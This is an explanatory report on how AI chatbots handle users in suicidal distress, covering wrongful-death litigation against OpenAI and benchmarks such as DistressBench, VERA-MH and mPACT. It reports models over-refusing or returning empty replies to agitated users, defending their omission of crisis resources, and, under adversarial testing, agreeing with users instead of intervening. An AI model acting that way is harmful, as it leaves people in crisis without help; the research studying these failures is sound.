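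Long use of ChatGPT is now also the subject of litigation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that the company uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it the same way for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

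Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the case with 12 others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift wrote that the litigation could last for years. Most recently, in August, lawyers were appointed to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

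Even if OpenAI's count of referrals is accurate, it doesn't show whether any of them led to help. The log of Sophie Rottenberg's conversations doesn't show this either.

### Ending the conversation or staying in it

To reduce these risks, a chatbot could end a long conversation about distress, or redirect the user to a human service without continuing the conversation. This would limit the time in which safeguards can weaken, and might prompt some people to turn to someone else. ChatGPT already does a milder version of this by suggesting a break during very long sessions.

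But a limit based only on conversation length could cut someone off when they are most distressed. The person could then open a new chat or switch to another company's product, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. Someone who feels like a burden might also take the ending as confirmation that they are one.

If safeguards weaken over a long conversation, that is also a poor reason to send the user away, because the company may be able to deal with the problem without the user noticing. It could have a second model check the whole conversation at intervals, or restart the chatbot from a summary while the user carries on. If these methods failed, the company would have a much stronger case for bringing in a human or ending the conversation.

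The chatbot can instead stay available and help the user build support elsewhere, which is a long-term form of bridging. On the fortieth Sunday, it might say to Ines, "You've written here most nights this month. Does your sister know how bad it has been?" If Ines already has a therapist, it could suggest that she tell the therapist about these conversations.

This approach could fail too. Ines might enjoy planning a message to her sister every week and never send it. A chatbot that keeps offering company while recommending other people may make them seem less necessary. It would also need to store very sensitive information and rely solely on her account of what happened outside the chat.

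Crisis services end each conversation, but most texters can write again whenever they need to. A chatbot could likewise sum up after a while, agree on one next step and stop asking questions that prolong the exchange, without locking the user out. If the user seemed to be in immediate danger, it should keep talking while it tried to bring in a human. On the present evidence, this approach seems safer than a fixed limit, and it doesn't treat an endless conversation as a success.

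With users' consent, OpenAI could randomly vary the timing of the break reminders it already sends, then ask users a week later how lonely they felt and whether they had seen friends or family. This would begin to separate the effects of long use from those of the troubles that lead people to it.

To learn whether a chatbot should end these conversations or continue them, researchers would need a longer trial with adults who often discuss distress with a chatbot but aren't in immediate danger. The chatbot would end each such conversation after 45 minutes and direct the person to human help in one group, while in the other it would continue the conversation and help the person find outside support. Trained people would be on call for both groups. After three months, the researchers would compare suicidal thoughts, loneliness, use of care and the number of people each participant had confided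 in. They would also ask whether participants had used other chatbots, since someone who had moved to a competitor would otherwise be counted as a success.

If the first group confided in more people and had no more suicidal thoughts than the second, companies would have good reason to set limits. If its members mostly moved to other chatbots or felt more alone, the limits would be harmful. The second approach would succeed only if people's lives outside the chat improved, however much they liked the conversations.

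## How AI chatbots respond to distress in tests

Most of what researchers know about how chatbots answer people in distress comes from tests, usually with invented users. A test can compare many models on the same messages without putting anyone in danger, and it can show how closely their replies follow clinicians' advice. In recent tests, leading models seldom write anything dangerous and usually notice a crisis, but they often leave out the next steps clinicians recommend.

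### How DistressBench scores a reply

Rein and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers, released the benchmark DistressBench in October 2026. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages for its 718 English conversations, which cover 23 kinds of distress, from loneliness and grief to suicide planning. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. The model writes every reply, but only its last one is scored.

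Each conversation has its own list of criteria, usually about ten, for what a good reply should do or avoid. A Google model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 more and gave each a weight from 1 to 20, depending on how much it mattered in that conversation. The score is a simple fraction:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

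Suppose Ines writes that everyone would be better off without her, and a chatbot answers much as Mark did. It says that this is a painful thought to be alone with and asks whether she is having thoughts of suicide. The table shows how this reply scores on one criterion for each of the benchmark's seven dimensions, using invented weights.

| Dimension | Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
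| Identification | Recognises possible suicidal thoughts | 18 | Yes |
| Compassion | Responds to her pain | 12 | Yes |
| De-escalation | Offers a step that could calm her tonight | 12 | No |
| Resources | Names a crisis line | 18 | No |
| Disclaimers | Says it is not a clinician | 4 | No |
| No moralising | Doesn't lecture or shame her | 6 | Yes |
| No harm | Contains nothing dangerous | 10 | Yes |

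The reply scores 46 points out of 80, or 57.5%. Adding a sentence with a crisis line's number would raise the score to 80%. Mark could wait to give the number until he knew more, but a model that is scored on this reply alone gets a higher score by including everything in it.

Three AI models judge every criterion, and the majority decides. To check these judges, three clinicians marked 2,908 criteria from 75 of the conversations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the panel's agreement with each clinician averaged 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians. A majority of three evens out individual slips, so the panel's higher figure doesn't show greater clinical knowledge. The researchers also rescored the tested models with three different AI judges. Scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average, but the top five models and their order didn't change.

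### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

The best of the 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria. The median model met 71.4%, and Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%. The clinicians' own reference answers scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria. But the clinicians could see the criteria when they prepared these answers, so their score doesn't show how a clinician would do without seeing them.

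| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| No harm | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identification | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models do well on criteria that only require them to avoid something, and worse on those that require them to act. In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one criterion for resources, such as the service or safety step that the clinician had specified.

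Most of the conversations in this third still offered the user some route to human help. In a random sample of 200 of them, 94.5% did so, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service at some point. The 5.5% that offered no route amount to about 2% of all the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis. In a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had suggested a route earlier and didn't repeat it in its last reply. The benchmark counts this as a miss, although a user might prefer not to be given the same number twice.

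Rein's team showed models their own reply beside a clinician's and asked which was better to send. The models usually chose their own. When the missed criterion was spelled out, they could nearly always tell which reply met it, so most of the omissions weren't failures of understanding. The models often defended leaving something out, and did so in 39.4% of their explanations about resources. The researchers say clinicians would have to settle who is right.

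Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, returned no text in 7.5% of attempts overall. The rate was 34.2% for conversations where the user was growing more agitated, but only 0.8% for those about suicide planning. A filter seems to have reacted more to anger than to danger. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. A benchmark that treats every refusal as safe would have counted these empty responses as successes.

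Meta's models took the first three places, and Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so readers may reasonably ask whether the test favours them. One of the three judges was also a Meta model, but removing it hurt the leading model's results no more than those of models from unrelated companies.

Muse Spark 1.2's lead is more likely due to the length of its replies. It wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers adjusted for length, the model dropped from first to seventh. They think the adjustment may go too far, because including a crisis line or a safety plan also makes a reply longer. They also point out that short and long replies left out resources about equally often after recognising a crisis, so brevity doesn't explain those omissions.

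### Noticing risk without asking about it

VERA-MH is an open-source test from Spring Health, a company that sells mental health care to employers. One language model plays the user, and another judges whether the chatbot detects risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, keeps the conversation supportive and respects the limits of AI.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared an AI judge with six of Spring Health's clinicians. They simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and three of the clinicians rated each conversation. The clinicians faulted the chatbot for failing to flag risk in only 1.5% of their ratings, but in 53.3% they faulted it for not finding out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe at that moment.

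Asking about suicide is one of the clearest differences between crisis services and chatbots. A 988 counsellor has to ask in every conversation, while the tested chatbots often responded to a warning sign with advice or sympathy without asking first, so their replies were based on a guess about how serious the danger was.

The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on the scale from chance to perfect, and the AI judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. When two clinicians disagreed, most commonly one saw best practice where the other saw a high potential for harm. The four AI judges the team tried missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that the clinicians' majority rated potentially harmful. Bentley and colleagues tested an earlier version of VERA-MH and say that updated versions need checking too.

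Rein's team reports that researchers have since used VERA-MH to test ten general-purpose models. The models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. DistressBench found the same weakness using different conversations and judges, so the weakness is unlikely to be a quirk of one test.

Judd and colleagues work at Sentio University, which trains therapists, and at UL Research Institutes, a non-profit safety organisation. The model they tested became less inviting as clients disclosed more, and it also responded differently depending on which risk factor came up.

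### Plain disclosures and hints

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026), an audit published in *JMIR Mental Health*, tested five models on 2,046 messages from 12 public collections of counselling transcripts, support forum posts and invented conversations. The team came from ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish research institute, and from universities and mental health practice elsewhere. Each model answered every message three times, and an AI judge rated the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

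Several models replied reliably to explicit disclosures. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek's V3.2 very rarely gave harmful answers, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so considerably more often. All five had trouble with indirect signs of risk, gave formulaic replies and often misread the user's situation. These were cheap or fast models from 2024 and 2025, so the differences between them are more informative today than the absolute rates of harmful answers.

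The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the five models tested. The team chose it because its ratings were closest to those of two human experts. They were within one point of the experts' ratings in 84% of cases, while the experts were within one point of each other in 95%. GPT-4o-mini's ratings don't seem to have favoured its own answers, since it was among the models with more unsafe answers.

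A test called mPACT led to a similar conclusion about hints. Fifty licensed clinicians designed its 300 role-plays about suicide, each lasting 10 to 15 turns. The test was made by mpathic, a Seattle company. *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), the press release that launched the test in May, says that mpathic works directly with leading AI labs. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* adds that the labs pay it for advice on how models handle such conversations.

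Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest overall score of six models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, told Axios that almost all the models struggled with subtler signs and that their advice tended to get worse in long conversations. Mpathic has an interest in finding faults that it can help correct, but the academic audit, which had no such interest, found the same weakness. Some models also missed early signs in Byun's turn-by-turn tests of risk detection.

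Newer chatbots spot suicide risk better than older ones, according to research that Axios covered in August (*Study*, 2026). The older systems more often produced harmful content with no safety response. But a reply can include a hotline and an expression of concern and still contain something dangerous.

### Less refusal does not mean less risk

Goel and colleagues tested whether models would respond better if they refused less. The team, from two American universities and the hospital group OSF HealthCare, gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts that mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An AI judge recorded whether each reply refused to engage and checked it for 29 possible problems, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving wrong information.

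Most of the models hardly ever refused when given no further instructions. The exceptions were mainly small models. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini had the highest rate, refusing or deflecting 21% to 28% of posts. Unsuitable replies were much more common than refusals. Depending on the model, 18% to 64% of replies to posts from a Reddit support forum had at least one problem.

The researchers then told the models which signs of suicidal thinking each Reddit post contained. Refusals by Llama 3.1 8B fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with a problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Three other models also got significantly worse, and none got significantly better. When Gemma 3 27B received similar labels for posts from X, it overlooked distress less often but gave wrong information far more often, including unsuitable support services.

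A one-page protocol written with clinicians worked much better. Its instructions covered how to acknowledge a disclosure, check immediate safety and help the person find support. The share of replies with a problem fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons. When the models also got the labels, at most 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a problem. The same team wrote the protocol and adapted the checklist, so part of this improvement may reflect how well the two match.

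Goel's team also examined the internals of some of the models and found that refusing to help people in distress seems to rely partly on the same mechanism as refusing dangerous requests. This may explain why a model can treat a plea for support as a request for something harmful.

### The companies' own results

AI companies publish a system card, a report on safety and abilities, with each major model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with this by changing its own app's system prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot gets before a user writes anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes that model's mental health results as comparable to Claude Opus 5's.

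A change to the app's instructions protects people who use the app, but it doesn't automatically reach people who use the same model through another company's product. Among the outside tests, DistressBench gave every model the same generic instructions and the Alicante audit gave none, so neither tested exactly what someone gets in ChatGPT or the Claude app. Goel's results show how much difference instructions can make.

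OpenAI published test scores with its October 2025 update to GPT-5. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on its mental health test, and from 87.4% to 93.3% on its test for users expressing an intention to harm themselves. OpenAI warns that the tests were new and that error rates on them don't represent ordinary use. A reply counted as acceptable if OpenAI's AI graders found no content in it that the company's policies disallow. A reply could therefore pass without helping the user, and DistressBench suggests that avoiding harmful content is now easier than helping.

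OpenAI's more recent tests have a more demanding design. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into a bad reply. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) adds a separate test, MentalHealthBench.

Anthropic also tests Claude on real conversations, which users shared anonymously through a feedback button. Claude takes over partway through a conversation that an older model has sometimes handled badly. Changing course is harder than responding well from the start, because Claude treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The test measures recovery from a mistake, which few outside tests do, but users who press a feedback button may not be typical of those in distress.

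### How closely the tests resemble real conversations

The outside tests differ in who writes the user's messages and how long the conversation lasts.

| Test | Made by | Who writes as the user | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistressBench | Scale AI | Clinicians and crisis counsellors, in advance | Usually one or three messages |
| VERA-MH | Spring Health | A language model | Up to 20 turns |
| mPACT | mpathic | Clinicians in role-plays | 10 to 15 turns |
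| Judd and colleagues | Sentio University and UL Research Institutes | Therapists and trainees | Seven messages |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez | ELLIS Alicante and partners | Mixed public sources, some invented | One message |
| Goel and colleagues | Two universities and OSF HealthCare | People posting on social media | One post |

A script makes comparisons fair because every model gets the same words, but a scripted user can't react. If a chatbot asked Ines whether she was having thoughts of suicide, her next scripted message might not answer. Rein and colleagues checked a small sample and found that at least 90% of the scripted messages still made sense after a new model's reply. They accept that a script can't show how a model adapts when someone's distress grows.

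Simulated users react to a chatbot's replies, but not always as people would. Spring Health's clinicians rated how realistically the simulated users communicated at 2.9 out of 5. The researchers had instructed the simulated users how openly to disclose their thoughts, and the clinicians' impressions matched those instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. If simulated users reveal risk more readily than real ones would, a chatbot may look better at noticing it than it is.

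By contrast, real people wrote the posts Goel used, but they wrote them for readers on Reddit or X. Somebody who posts to a support forum has already put the problem into words, whereas someone who opens a chatbot for help with an essay might mention it only in passing.

Short tests also reveal little about the gradual failures that can appear over weeks of use. Models scored lower in DistressBench's longer conversations than in its single-message ones (68.5% compared with 74.2%), but the longer ones may have been harder. The researchers also had clinicians rate each reply, but withdrew that analysis because the ratings agreed hardly better than chance.

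DistressBench includes a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which professional testers tried to make one Google model fail. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to agree with the user when it should have intervened. These results show that such failures are possible but don't measure how often they happen to ordinary users.

DistressBench is also limited to English and American crisis services, so a high score is little evidence of how a model would do in other languages or countries. Rein's team plans versions for other countries.

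### What the tests reward and what texters value

Test makers and crisis services both want the chatbot or counsellor to recognise distress, respond kindly, avoid lecturing and connect the person to others. They disagree more about how much to say and when to say it.

A typical reply from Muse Spark 1.2 is probably longer than all the messages in a typical crisis text conversation combined. Ines's first messages were only a line or two long. A reply that covered her exams, her parents, her safety, three coping exercises and two helplines might meet nearly every criterion but be too long for her to read that night.

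Counsellors can also spread their work over many messages. They usually listen before they suggest solutions, unless the danger is immediate. A test that scores only one reply can't credit a model for listening first. It rewards the model for offering solutions after hearing very little from the person, which young adults disliked when human counsellors did it.

Crisis services consider referral important, and a person in immediate danger needs a number to contact straight away, but trials suggest that many people never use a service they are told about. DistressBench gives credit for naming the right service. VERA-MH's best rating also requires the chatbot to address whatever is stopping the person from seeking help. VERA-MH marks down resources that are overwhelming or poorly targeted, as well as robotic and repetitive replies. On these points, its criteria are closer to what texters have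 asked for.

The low scores for disclaimers are less alarming than they look. Every DistressBench conversation started with a disclaimer criterion because the drafting model was required to include one. Clinicians later gave these criteria only about 5% of the total weight, and excluding them from the score raises a model's result by less than four percentage points.

The largest gap in these tests is that they don't measure whether a reply feels written for the person receiving it. Reflecting specific details is the best-supported counselling technique, and perceived concern is most strongly linked to how texters rate a conversation. Clinicians can write a criterion about a detail in the user's message, but none of these tests records whether the person who sent it felt understood. Scoring replies one at a time also hides repetition between them.

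### Whether a better score means a better outcome

None of these tests followed anyone who had received the replies. Goel and colleagues say that their measures can't show whether a reply would feel supportive, encourage someone to seek help or improve their outcome. Bentley's team showed that an AI judge can apply a set of criteria much as clinicians do, but this is useful only if the criteria are right.

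DistressBench offers one indirect check of its scores. Clinicians marked 492 replies against its criteria and said whether they would send each one to the user. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, and the others met 58.2%. If one reply of each kind were picked at random, the one they would send would score higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if scores were unrelated to their choices. Even this modest link is uncertain, because the same clinician made both judgments and the clinicians hardly agreed on which replies they would send. Rein and colleagues therefore describe the score as a measure of how well replies meet the criteria, rather than of the care delivered.

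A very low score can show that a model is unsafe without a trial, for example if the model often fails to notice that someone is suicidal or gives dangerous information. The difference between 75% and 85% is harder to interpret, especially when the extra points might come from longer replies, because a company could raise its score by that much without helping users.

Researchers could test some of the criteria using crisis services' records. They could write general versions, such as whether a counsellor asks about suicide, suggests a way to calm down or names a suitable service, and have AI judges apply them to past conversations. They would have to correct for easy conversations, as Zhang's team did, because these would distort a direct comparison.

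If texters felt less suicidal after talking to counsellors who met more of the criteria, the tests would have a much firmer basis. If only two or three criteria made a difference, test makers would know which to weight most. Researchers would still have to check the result with chatbots. They could randomly assign consenting adults at lower risk to one of two versions of a chatbot that both avoid harmful content but score differently on the other criteria, with a trained person standing by. A week later, they would ask participants whether they felt better and whether they had talked to somebody.
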